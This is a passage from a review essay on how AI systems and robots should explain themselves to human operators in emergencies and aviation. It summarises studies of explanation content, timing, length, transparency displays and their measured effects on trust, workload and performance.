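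The system could also avoid explaining by doing what the operator expects. On the maps that Chakraborti and colleagues used, this nearly tripled the average plan cost, from 5.5 for the robot's own best plans to 16 for the plans that looked best on the person's outdated map.

### How people handled these explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the approach in a two-part mock search and rescue task. In the first part, students played the robot. They saw a correct map and a plan, and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to show that the plan would work and was the best available. Twelve students received only this instruction, and most of their explanations included every difference between the maps. Ten others were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections.

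The students tended to agree that map corrections were necessary to explain a plan, but were less sure that the corrections were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the plan with particular alternatives or worked out the costs.

In the second part, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They saw a robot's plan on a map that might be out of date, and had to judge whether the plan was the best one or just a workable one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for one were usually right. They could have scored well by believing the robot, since for most explanations the right answer was that the plan was the best one. But they also did well on maps where the explanation showed only that the plan would work, which suggests that they were reading the corrections.

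The study shows that people can understand explanations of this kind, but it could not measure how much the explanations help because every group received them. The participants were also young adults solving map puzzles, not commanders at a fire.

Two of the method's assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. The first is that the system knows what the operator believes. The experimenters ensured this by giving out the maps, but real operators' beliefs are much harder to obtain, and Chakraborti and colleagues accept that a system would have to learn them. The second is that the operator can work out the best plan once her facts are right. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map, which Chakraborti and colleagues attribute to caution and the effort of planning. For the operator in the example, "bridge closed; detour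 takes 20 minutes" might therefore be a better explanation than "bridge closed" alone, even though she knows both travel times.

### What air traffic controllers want explained

Fennedy and colleagues asked operators what they would need explanations for, rather than starting from a method. They interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries, each for two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detects that two aircraft are getting too close and advises turning one and changing the other's altitude. They then considered 11 goals that might lead them to want an explanation.

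All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted to know why the system had treated two similar conflicts differently, and six wanted explanations to learn from the system. Only half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advice. One controller said that an explanation could completely change their decision, but another said they usually wouldn't need one after rejecting the advice. Seven did not need an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment.

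When the controllers ranked the goals by importance, ensuring safety came at the top and the goals involving reports and supervisors came near the bottom, though with only eight people the differences were not statistically significant. So although almost all the controllers wanted explanations in reports, that doesn't mean explanations matter most there. A controller can't write down the reasons for a piece of advice without knowing them, but in live traffic she can fall back on her own judgment.

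The controllers' lack of interest in explanations for advice they agree with is understandable, but that advice can still rest on an error. Suppose a controller wants to turn an aircraft left because of crossing traffic, and the system recommends the same turn because it has the wrong altitude for another aircraft. The advice is right this time, but without seeing the system's reason, the controller would not discover the error before the next recommendation.

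Five of the eight controllers saw no need for explanations when they doubted whether to trust a new system. One said distrust would make them sceptical of any explanation. This is awkward for designers who hope to earn trust by explaining, although another controller thought explanations would make the system more comfortable to use. The controllers were all answering about an imagined system, so they described what they expected to want, which may differ from what would help them.

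### How little is enough?

Chakraborti and colleagues favour small explanations because irrelevant information adds to the operator's workload and can reduce her situation awareness. Mueller and colleagues likewise expect good explanations to include only a few causes and steps. But how much an explanation needs to contain depends on its purpose, and model reconciliation addresses only whether the plan is the best one available.

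The bridge closure is enough to justify taking the valley road if the bridge really is closed. If the report of the closure is three hours old, the operator may want to call someone and check. The method's test of completeness doesn't require the system to mention the report's age, because the age doesn't change which route looks best. Even a short explanation should therefore include any doubt that would lead the operator to act differently.

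A small explanation can also stop working later. In a variant of the example, a new link road cut the detour to 12 minutes, but a landslide has since blocked that road. The operator knows about neither. Telling her that the bridge is closed convinces her, but partly because she still believes the detour takes 20 minutes. The next day, the system mentions the link road when explaining a different journey. She still doesn't know about the landslide, so she calculates that yesterday's engine could have arrived two minutes sooner, and has reason to doubt a decision that was correct. Chakraborti and colleagues define a larger kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the system explains later, but they did not test it.

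In an older proposal from the work on MYCIN, *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe gave each concept in a medical explanation separate scores for complexity and importance. Their prototype skipped concepts that were too simple or too complex for the user, unless their importance score was high enough. For example, when a user with little expertise asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the prototype explained that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. It gave the details of bone breakdown only on request.

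Scoring importance separately from complexity is a good idea, because a fact can be hard to understand and still be the one that matters. But somebody had to assign the scores when entering the knowledge, before anyone knew who would ask or why. The flooded footpath should score low in an explanation of the fire engine's route but high for a crew searching the riverbank on foot. It is better to put such a fact on a map that everyone can see, where the crew can find it without waiting for the system to explain a plan that depends on it.

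## When should an explanation come, and how long should it be?

An operator can use an explanation only if she has time to read it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) sorts explanations by whether they come before, during or after the event they explain. For example, a fire crew whose robot avoids staircases could learn the reason at the morning briefing, from a screen as the robot turns away, or in the debriefing. EASA asks companies to define the timing for their own products. Researchers disagree about how much to explain during a task.

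### Live displays or better preparation?

Endsley thinks machine learning makes live displays more important, because operators' mental models go out of date. A learned system may change daily, weekly or monthly, so an organisation "can't just train once and be done", as she put it in 2019. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, she adds that operators can't look into the reasons for every action while a situation is developing. They therefore have to rely on the display, which can show what the system is doing now and how well it is performing, even after a change.

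Some evidence supports her. She cites a review of automation accidents and incidents in which two of the biggest factors were people's poor understanding of the automation and the difficulty of seeing what it was doing. The National Academies cite a separate review of 15 studies, which found that transparency helps people who have lost track of what automation is doing. But neither finding shows that a live display works better than training, and poor understanding is a reason to improve both.

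Endsley's argument also has a gap, because people use their mental models to interpret displays. Suppose an update makes a robot slow down on wet floors. A firefighter who doesn't know this may see on her screen that the robot is slowing down and conclude that something is in its way.

The researcher Christopher Miller (not the Tim Miller who reviewed how people explain things) would move much of the explaining out of the task. This is called displaced transparency, because the operator gets the information at a different time from the action it concerns. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, build on Miller's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

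1. An AI system can assess a situation so quickly that someone has to act before the operator has understood an explanation.
2. Reading the explanation takes attention away from the task when she has the least to spare.
3. A busy operator also learns and remembers little about how the system works, so the explanation won't help her much next time.
4. Designers should therefore explain more in training, in planning and briefings, and in reviews afterwards.
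5. A well-prepared operator then needs less information during the task.

Barber and colleagues apply this to software that proposes ways of stopping small hostile drones. The software sometimes acts on its own, which can confuse operators who don't know the conditions under which it is allowed to. A briefing could cover those conditions in advance, so the screen would only have to show that one had been met. As evidence for the first step, they cite military exercises with drone swarms in which a human operator could not respond as fast as the AI. They have designed an experiment to test the benefits of spreading explanations across training, briefing, task and review, but the paper gives no results.

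The two positions are largely compatible. Endsley also wants refresher training and tools that explain a system's abilities and limits, and Barber and colleagues would keep brief clarifications on the live screen. Both agree that long explanations don't fit into a busy task.

They differ on how far preparation can replace a display. The answer depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. A briefing can explain how a robot chooses its routes, but not which route it will choose an hour later. If a supplier updates the robot only on announced dates, a briefing can cover each change. EASA has proposed a rule of this kind for aviation. If the robot keeps learning during the operation, any briefing will go out of date, and Endsley's argument is much stronger.

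### What fits into 20 seconds?

Suppose a robot advises its operator to pull it out of a corridor, and she has 20 seconds to accept or reject the advice. The reading times in the table are invented.

| What she reads | Reading time | Total so far | Left of 20 seconds | Left of five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status: "Stopped, advises retreat" | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 18 seconds | 298 seconds |
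| One-line reason: "Heat rising behind door 6" | 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 13 seconds | 293 seconds |
| Full account: readings, alternatives, past errors | 25 seconds | 32 seconds | Does not fit | 268 seconds |

With 20 seconds, she can read the status and the reason and still have 13 seconds to check the camera, decide and respond. The full account would take too long even if she read nothing else, so it has to wait for the debriefing. But if the full account contains a fact that would change her decision, such as a heat sensor that failed this morning, that fact belongs in the one-line reason.

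With five minutes, she can read everything and have almost four and a half minutes left. But if radio calls and a second robot take up all but 30 seconds, she can't finish the 32 seconds of reading. Similarly, if three robots need decisions within the same 20 seconds, reading the status and reason for each takes 21 seconds in total, so even the short version is too long. A designer therefore has to estimate how much time the operator can spare for reading, which may be much less than the time until the deadline.

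A system can sometimes give its operator more time to think by explaining an action before it happens. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes software that does this for ships that steer themselves under human supervision. The software simulates the ship and nearby vessels in five-second steps and reruns its collision-avoidance planner at each step. When the planner first departs from the autopilot's settings in the simulation, the software explains the coming manoeuvre and shows an alternative. Predictions become less reliable further into the future, so the software limits how far ahead in time it simulates.

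*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes explanations lasting two or three seconds when people are under pressure, which would rule out even the one-line reason in the table. That figure comes from a design proposal, not a test. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, so "Heat rising behind door 6" is a better opening than "Following analysis of several sensors".

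### Supervising several drones

One person may have to supervise several machines that all give explanations at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using an interface for drones that search for people in emergencies. The interface shows the drones on a map, with their video streams at the side of the screen. A drone flies lower and slower when it detects mist, and starts to follow a person when it detects one.

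In the first version, every such event opened a box that gave the drone's action, its reason and the changes to its flight. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings to 26 students in a course on drone software. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then moved the event and the action into a short label next to the drone on the map. The detailed box, which now included video frames as evidence, opened only if the drone's confidence fell below a threshold.

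The researchers tested the new version with 78 online workers, who each watched one of five videos of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. They froze each video after a drone had explained itself and asked viewers what was going on. When a single drone correctly reported mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. In two other videos, two drones reported events at the same time. Among the online workers, 64% understood both events with minimal explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones.

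This result supports Miller's concern about attention, but only weakly, because an average of about 16 online workers watched each video and a few people could account for much of the difference. The shorter explanations also did not make the job feel easier. The median workload rating was 86 with minimal explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, compared with 66 and 72.5 in the two videos with a single event. The number of events seems to have affected workload more than the length of the explanations did.

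Viewers also had less time to check the drones' reports. With one event, more than 80% of the online workers looked at the drone's video stream or mentioned wanting to. With two events, only about 20% reported viewing both streams. In the time budget above, a longer explanation would use up the seconds the operator needs to look at the camera.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information, because viewers correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were. This limit is a sensible starting point, but it is based on what people could recall after watching a recording. Operators may be able to handle more details if they can look back at the screen, or fewer if they also have to fly a drone.

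### Should the operator have to ask?

Designers can make explanations available on request, so operators who don't need them lose no time. But an operator has to suspect something is wrong before she asks, and asking takes effort. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang chose to display explanations automatically because drone missions leave little time for requests.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested a related kind of choice by letting operators in an uncrewed-vehicle task select how much information the automation gave them. More transparency helped people use the automation more accurately, but those who chose the level themselves were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting. Operators may like having the choice, but a designer shouldn't count on it to improve their decisions.

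Alternatively, the system can decide when to explain. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's detailed box opens when the drone's confidence is low, which works only if confidence is lower when the drone is wrong. In the video with minimal explanations for two events, one drone reported mist that wasn't there. Its confidence was high, so the box stayed closed, and only two of the seven experienced viewers noticed the mistake.

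Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest ranking explanations by the consequences of an action as well as by the drone's uncertainty. Under this rule, a drone would still give evidence for a confident report if that report would send a crew into a burning building. However, the operator may miss less important actions. When the system needs help, its request should be easy to notice. In another video, a drone with a mechanical failure displayed a blinking request for manual control, and six of the seven experienced viewers noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

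### From summary to detail

An interface can also offer explanations in layers, so the operator can read a summary first and open the details if she has time. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) presents such an interface, designed for air traffic controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. Its assistant recommends the order in which aircraft should use the airport's single runway.

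Construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think about distant events abstractly and about near ones in concrete detail. An earlier design for military information systems used the theory to define six layers of detail, from a main claim, which takes about ten seconds to absorb, to a complete record, which takes more than an hour. Venditti and colleagues kept four of the layers and shortened the times.

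| Layer | What the controller sees | When | Time to absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Before and during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and a brief reason | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes | After work | 1 to 5 minutes |

Controllers open the second layer by moving the mouse over an aircraft's position in the sequence, and the third by clicking on it. A typical second-layer message gives the expected time on the runway and the aircraft that is now first. It leaves out why that aircraft moved up, such as a change in speed, so a controller who wants to know the cause may have to open the third layer.

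The theory only loosely supports the design. It suggests that people think in concrete detail about what is happening now, yet the design gives controllers a summary in the moment and saves most of the detail for later. The time limits justify the design better. So far, Venditti and colleagues have tried it with controllers only in early sessions with simple prototypes, so these limits are targets rather than measured reading times.

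### Adapting to the operator

Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less information during a task as their mental models improve. A new firefighter might need to read why a robot keeps away from hot doors, while her experienced colleague needs only the word "heat". RescueBot's adaptive version varied its messages with the situation, but adapting to a person's knowledge is harder because the system has to track what that person has learned. After an update, the system would also have to explain what changed.

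People also differ in how much they can take in. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found signs that the ability to use such information depends on how well a person controls their attention. Two operators with the same training might therefore need different displays.

Trust is a less reliable guide to how detailed an explanation should be. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, whereas *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* proposes giving calm, trusting users longer and more complex explanations. A designer could avoid choosing between these opposite rules by adapting explanations to the operator's knowledge and workload instead.

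### Putting a price on detail

Designers usually decide by judgement how much detail to leave out. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a mathematical method instead. It groups similar cases together and looks for the grouping that gives the largest value of

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

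Here X is the full set of details, Y is what the person needs to predict, and Z is the simplified explanation. I(Y;Z) measures how much the explanation reveals about Y, and I(X;Z) measures how much detail it keeps. Both are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. β is the penalty for each bit of detail, so a higher β favours simpler explanations.

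Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach any of four rooms next. It will enter A and B but avoid C and D. Rooms A and C are upstairs. The operator needs to predict whether the robot will enter the room it reaches.

| Explanation | Detail kept, I(X;Z) | Useful information, I(Y;Z) | Value if β = 0.5 | Value if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes each room separately | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | −2 |
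| Groups A with B, and C with D | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Groups the rooms by floor | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Treats all rooms alike | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

With the lower penalty on detail, the best explanation sorts the rooms into those the robot will enter and those it will avoid. This is as useful to the operator as describing every room, with half the detail. With the higher penalty, the added detail isn't worth including, so the best explanation doesn't distinguish between the rooms at all. Grouping the rooms by floor is a bad choice with either penalty because it takes effort to read and doesn't help her predict anything.

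Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. In one experiment, 51 participants saw heat maps that simplified the rewards on a grid of 25 squares. They ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would earn the most, and rated their workload. Some maps grouped the squares in unhelpful ways, such as by column, so the researchers could vary usefulness separately from detail. They measured usefulness by distortion, the average squared error of the best possible predictions of the rewards from the map.

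People understood less from maps with more distortion. The correlation between distortion and correct rankings was −0.83 on a grid with random rewards and −0.97 on a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Detail and workload were less strongly correlated, at 0.53 on the first grid and 0.23 on the second, and the second correlation could easily have arisen by chance. When the researchers combined the two grids and allowed for differences between participants, more detail was associated with more workload.

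A second experiment, with 47 participants, used rewards that depended on colours. Distortion again went with poorer rankings, but it had no clear effect on how well people chose paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this was because some participants guessed the best path, and because the explanation appeared separately from the grid where people drew their paths, so they had to translate between the two. The way a designer presents an explanation can therefore matter as much as the amount of information in it.

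Sanneman and colleagues propose that designers set a maximum workload, find the amount of detail that corresponds to it, and then choose the explanation with the least distortion. The procedure is clear, but it requires knowing the function the system actually follows, which is often unavailable for a learned system. The exact calculations also slow down as problems grow. The participants had no time limit, so a designer who needs an explanation to take at most 20 seconds to read would still have to measure operators' reading times.

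## Do operators work better with transparency and explanations?

Operators usually know more about a system that reports what it is doing, and in some experiments they also use it better. Researchers have found less evidence that adding the system's reasons helps much more. Many experiments can't isolate the effect of the reasons, because they add them together with something else or compare a robot that explains itself with one that sends no messages.

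Suppose a fire brigade tests three versions of a search robot. The first drives in silence, the second reports "Turning back", and the third reports "Turning back because of debris in the corridor". If crews do better with the second version than with the first, knowing what the robot was doing helped them. Knowing the reason helped only if they do better still with the third. If the brigade didn't test the second version, it might choose a robot that gives reasons when status messages would have been enough.

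### Displays that show more

Mercado and colleagues classed reasons as part of transparency, but their 2016 route-planning study is some of the best evidence that giving operators reasons helps. Adding the software's reasoning to its proposed plans raised correct use (accepting good advice) by 11% and correct rejection (turning down bad advice) by 12%. Adding predictions and uncertainty then raised correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%.

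The uneven effect of the second step makes sense, because a warning that a plan rests on doubtful data gives the operator a reason to check it but doesn't make a good plan look any better.

Extra information also takes attention, and researchers disagree about how much it adds to operators' workload. In 2022, Verhagen and colleagues looked at the study by Mercado and colleagues and two related ones, and concluded that performance and trust rose without an increase in workload. Four years later, however, Verhagen summarised the research as showing that situation awareness, trust and performance often improve, but workload often gets worse.

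The clearest warning comes from a study of professional pilots. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do several tasks at once in a computer exercise. Automation could take over part of the work when a model estimated that a pilot's workload called for it. The display showed the automation's state and rationale in only some sessions. The researchers also varied whether the pilot agreed to each handover or the system forced it.

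Contrary to expectations, the fuller display increased the aviators' workload. They also became worse at juggling tasks and monitoring the systems. They understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next, both of which a rationale is supposed to improve. The fuller display did not reliably raise trust either.

Voluntary handovers helped much more. They strongly protected the pilots' understanding when control changed hands, and the pilots relied on the automation more appropriately. Perhaps this is partly because a pilot who has just agreed to hand over a task already knows who is doing it, which is some of what the display would show. The worst combination was a forced handover with the fuller display.

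Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's state and rationale by default, and showing them only in selected phases or on request. This goes further than their results, because the fuller display added status and rationale together, and status alone might have hindered the pilots very little. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with uncrewed vehicles also gives a reason for caution about showing information on request, because operators who chose their own level of transparency were no more accurate than those with a fixed level.

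A software agent can also share more than its team needs. Verhagen and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Sun and Miller that used a simulated task of collecting coloured blocks from rooms in a set order. When the task required joint actions, it worked better for the agent to share only its goals with the human than to share its knowledge of the world as well. In the same kind of task, Harbers and colleagues found that explanations improved people's experience but not always the team's performance.

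### RescueBot in four versions

Verhagen and colleagues assigned 72 people to a silent, transparent, explainable or adaptive version of RescueBot, a virtual rescue robot, with 18 people per version. Everyone did two tasks. In one, the participant and the robot each had four victims to rescue and their own drop zone, so they hardly depended on each other. In the other, they shared all eight victims and one drop zone, and the robot needed help with some victims.

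The adaptive robot gave most of its reasons only once, then reported its actions without explaining them. But it kept explaining why it was moving to an area, whether to look for a victim or to fetch one. When less than five minutes remained, it also stopped reporting that it was searching a whole area or carrying a victim to the drop zone.

Some results in the table are mean ranks. These come from ordering all 144 scores (two per participant) from lowest to highest and averaging the positions for each version. A version that made no difference would have a mean rank of about 72.

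| Measure | Silent | Transparent | Explainable | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, low interdependence (% correct) | 18 | 42 | 47 | 44 |
| Situation awareness, high interdependence (% correct) | 56 | 59 | 71 | 69 |
| Workload, low interdependence (0–100) | 39 | 35 | 30 | 34 |
| Workload, high interdependence (0–100) | 45 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| Trust (mean rank) | 33 | 85 | 84 | 88 |
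| Reliance (mean rank) | 56 | 70 | 78 | 86 |
| Team performance (mean rank) | 55 | 78 | 82 | 75 |

The clearest result was that people trusted all three robots that reported on themselves much more than the silent one. Trust scores for those three were nearly identical, so giving reasons added no measurable trust beyond what disclosure produced. People also trusted the robot less in the task where they depended on it more. It had to ask for help in that task, which may have made it look less capable.

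Workload did not rise with the number of messages. Participants with the explainable robot reported slightly less workload than those with the silent one, though the difference could be due to chance. Verhagen and colleagues found no sign that adding reasons to disclosure makes the job harder, the opposite of the result for the Army aviators.

### What reasons did for situation awareness

The explainable robot seems to stand out only on situation awareness. The researchers paused each task twice and asked participants eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and what it had found. When interdependence was low, participants with any of the three reporting robots did far better than those with the silent one, whose scores were close to what guessing among five options would produce. When interdependence was high, only the explainable robot produced a reliable improvement over the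 silent one.

In closely knit teams, only the explainable robot differed reliably from the silent one. But the test found no reliable difference between the explainable robot and the transparent one, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of giving reasons. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that giving reasons works better than disclosure in such teams.

The gap between those two was 12 percentage points, so there may well be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. By a standard calculation, an experiment with groups of 18 and scores this spread out has a good chance of detecting a gap of about 15 points or more, but would often miss a smaller one.

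The choice of questions may also explain the gap. In the highly interdependent task, two of the eight questions asked which victims RescueBot was unable to carry and which it was unable to identify. The explainable robot answered both in its messages, stating that it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults and unable to distinguish between injured babies. The adaptive robot gave the same reasons, but only once. Participants with the silent or transparent robot had to infer these limits from its requests for help. Each question was worth 12.5 points, so one more correct answer would account for the whole difference.

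That would still be a benefit, because a firefighter who knows what her robot can't do will plan better than one who has to work it out from its requests. But the benefit would come from knowing the robot's limits, which a five-minute briefing could also teach her, rather than from better understanding what the robot was doing at the time.

The same two questions make it risky to compare the tasks. Participants with the silent robot scored 18% in one task and 56% in the other. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a teammate they depend on. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the silent robot sent requests for help in the second task, or because three of the eight questions were different.

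### Did the teams rescue more people?

The measure of team performance combined the time left, the share of victims rescued and the share rescued in the right order. Teams with the reporting robots ranked higher than teams with the silent one, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

Better situation awareness was associated with better team performance. Each extra percentage point of awareness went with an extra 0.27 points of performance when interdependence was high, but only 0.10 points when it was low. If awareness caused the improvement, the explainable robot's 15-point advantage in awareness over the silent robot in the harder task would be worth about 4 points of performance, which may be too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Good performance may also improve awareness, since a participant who is coping well has more time to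 watch the robot.

In the highly interdependent task, each additional message that participants themselves sent to the robot was associated with a performance score 0.7 points higher. Participants whose robot reported to them sent more messages in that task than in the easier one, while those with the silent robot sent about the same number in both. A robot that discloses more may therefore get more information back, which it can use to avoid searching a room twice.

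Giving reasons most clearly affected how people divided the work with the robot. Verhagen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of victims whom the participant found first but left for RescueBot to rescue. Participants relied more on the explainable and adaptive robots than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent one. The researchers suspect that messages such as "Moving to area 3 to pick up the elderly woman" increased reliance by making it clear which victims people could leave to the robot.

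This kind of reliance can be good or bad. RescueBot moved more slowly than the participants, so leaving a victim to the robot could waste time as well as save it. The measure shows that people coordinated differently, but not whether they chose well.

The adaptive robot did about as well as the explainable one on every measure while giving fewer reasons. That fits the idea that operators add a reason to their mental model the first time they see it and don't need it repeated. Designers could spare operators a lot of reading by leaving out the repeats, though groups of 18 are too small to prove that the two versions work equally well. The adaptive robot also kept explaining its movements, and those explanations may have mattered most.

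### Explaining who should decide

Verhagen later tested explanations about a moral matter in an experiment with 72 people. Participants supervised a virtual firefighting robot as it searched 14 offices in a burning building. Some decisions during the search were difficult, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each of these decisions was, on a scale from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive ones itself and passed the others to the participant, who could change this allocation at any time.

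The predictions came from simple formulas based on how 54 people had rated similar situations. For sending in a rescuer, the formula was

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

R is the number of minutes the building can still burn before it collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a dangerous temperature and a victim far from the source, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47.

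Every participant worked with two robots. The first handed any decision above 3.5 to the human, including this one. The second handed over only decisions above 5.0, so it would make this one itself. In practice, the first robot handed over 71% of the decisions and the second 19%.

All participants saw the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a chart showing how much each factor had raised or lowered the prediction. A third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written in advance.

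The chart of factors is the purest explanation of the three because it gives the causes of the robot's choice, but it had almost no effect. People who saw it overruled the robot about as often as those who got no additional information. People who saw the consequences overruled it more often, mostly to make the decisions themselves. With the more autonomous robot, they did so more often as the sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such trend.

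Verhagen thinks that information about the consequences reminded people of their responsibility. It may also have been more useful. Someone deciding whether to send a colleague into a hot building needs to know what could go wrong there, and learns little from how much the temperature added to a score. An accurate account of the robot's reasoning can therefore be less helpful than information about the decision itself.

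The effect was small, however, and participants probably still intervened too little. In the survey behind the formulas, respondents began to feel uncomfortable about a machine deciding at a sensitivity of around 4.2. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions at or above that level for itself, participants took back only about 27% of them. The explanations had no clear effect on trust in the robots or on the number of victims rescued, but most teams rescued every victim anyway.

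The amount of autonomy mattered more than the explanations. Participants agreed more with the robot that involved them more, and rated it as more ethical. Yet only 53% noticed that the two robots differed, even though one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Each explanation covered a single decision, and participants evidently found it hard to infer a robot's general policy from them. Verhagen suggests adding explanations of the robot's overall behaviour. One sentence before the task, stating when the robot would hand over decisions, might have helped more than any of the charts.

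### Which kinds of explanation help?

Comparisons between kinds of explanation suggest the same conclusion. The largest, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tested six kinds on 286 people and included a condition with no explanation. The six were lists of important features, probability scores, decision trees, similar past cases, explanations in ordinary language, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to give another answer. The study emphasizes the benefits of counterfactual explanations.

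A counterfactual such as "the robot would have used the side door if that door were 20 centimetres wider" resembles the contrastive explanations that people give each other. Unlike a list of features, it also shows the operator what she could change.

The same study found that people who considered a system more explainable also trusted it more and performed better with it. This correlation is encouraging, but causation may run the other way, since people may rate a system as clear because their task is going well.

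Detailed explanations may help operators more when the answer is uncertain. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, participants diagnosed faults in a spacecraft with the help of an AI system. They did significantly worse when the evidence left the diagnosis uncertain, and the most advanced explanations improved their performance most in those cases. An operator can check the system's answer without much help when the evidence clearly points to one fault, but she needs to see how the system chose between faults when several would fit.

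This is awkward for designers who want to keep explanations short in an emergency, because emergencies are often uncertain. A robot might give only a few words when the evidence is clear and more when it isn't, if the operator has time to read them.

### A robot that people liked and used slowly

Verhagen compared TEAMS, the firefighting robot that proposes destinations and explains them, with remote control by joystick, and which worked better depended on the measure. Four people tried both, for up to 15 minutes each. They typically crashed three times with the joystick and no more than once with TEAMS, and they found TEAMS less frustrating. But with TEAMS they typically explored 38% of the rooms and found a third of the victims, compared with 88% of the rooms and three-quarters of the victims with the joystick.

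For a fire brigade, finding fewer victims would be a serious drawback. Four people are too few to show that TEAMS is slower in general, and Verhagen expects that practice and faster software would help. A survey covering only frustration would still have made TEAMS look like a clear success.

The 26 people who watched recordings preferred remote control. They thought a remote-control operator would be more aware of the situation, and they rated remote control 65 out of 100 for usability, compared with 47 for TEAMS. They trusted the two robots about equally. One expert who had steered firefighting robots watched the same recordings and favoured TEAMS, because he knew how hard it is to steer by camera in smoke. He still wanted the option of full manual control, since three suggested destinations won't always be enough.

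This is only weak evidence about the effect of explanations. TEAMS differs from the joystick in who steers, in how much the screen shows and in whether the robot gives reasons, so any of these differences could have caused the results. The most direct evidence is that two of the four users said they hardly looked at the chart explaining the destinations. A version of TEAMS without the chart would have made a better comparison.

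### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what operators need the information for. RescueBot's movements affected what the participant should do next, so a message about them could save a wasted trip. The Army aviators had less use for such messages. Once the automation had taken over a task, they had other tasks to attend to, and messages about what it was doing competed for their attention.

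The two groups also had different amounts of attention to spare. RescueBot's participants read short lines in a chat window while moving a figure around a simple grid. The aviators were doing several tasks at once while the experimenters varied their workload. A finding that explanations don't add workload in a calm exercise is weak evidence that they won't add it in a cockpit or a burning building.

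Results also depend on how much people have already been told. Adding reasons to good disclosure helps them less than introducing disclosure where there was almost none, especially in a simple task where they can guess most of the reasons. RescueBot's world had nine areas and a fixed order of victims, so few of its decisions were puzzling. Reasons might be worth more in a complicated operation, where there would be more to explain. Verhagen and colleagues also left out contrastive and counterfactual explanations because they would have made the messages much longer.

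The results also depend on who takes part. Both 72-person experiments recruited mainly through universities and personal contacts, and most participants were between 25 and 34. People who have never searched a burning building may need reasons that a firefighter would find obvious, and they may not notice when a reason is bad. The aviators were professionals, but there were only 24 of them, and they worked on a general-purpose exercise rather than in an aircraft.

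Most of these experiments also took place in simulators and lasted no more than an hour or two. The 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* points out that physical robots bring further difficulties, such as unreliable communication and the transfer of control between human and machine. It also describes people becoming more comfortable relying on an autonomous drone over time, which a single session can't capture. The National Academies committee expected explanations to be valuable partly because systems change and training never covers everything, but a short experiment with an unchanging robot can't test whether explanations help for those reasons.

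RescueBot and the robots in the moral-decision experiment followed rules written by their designers, who therefore knew the real reasons for the robots' actions and could put them in the messages. A learned system's explanation may be plausible but wrong, or it may give the true reason for a bad decision. RescueBot asked for help whenever it couldn't identify a victim and never guessed, so its participants had no chance to make a mistake by trusting a convincing explanation.

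## When does an explanation mislead the operator?

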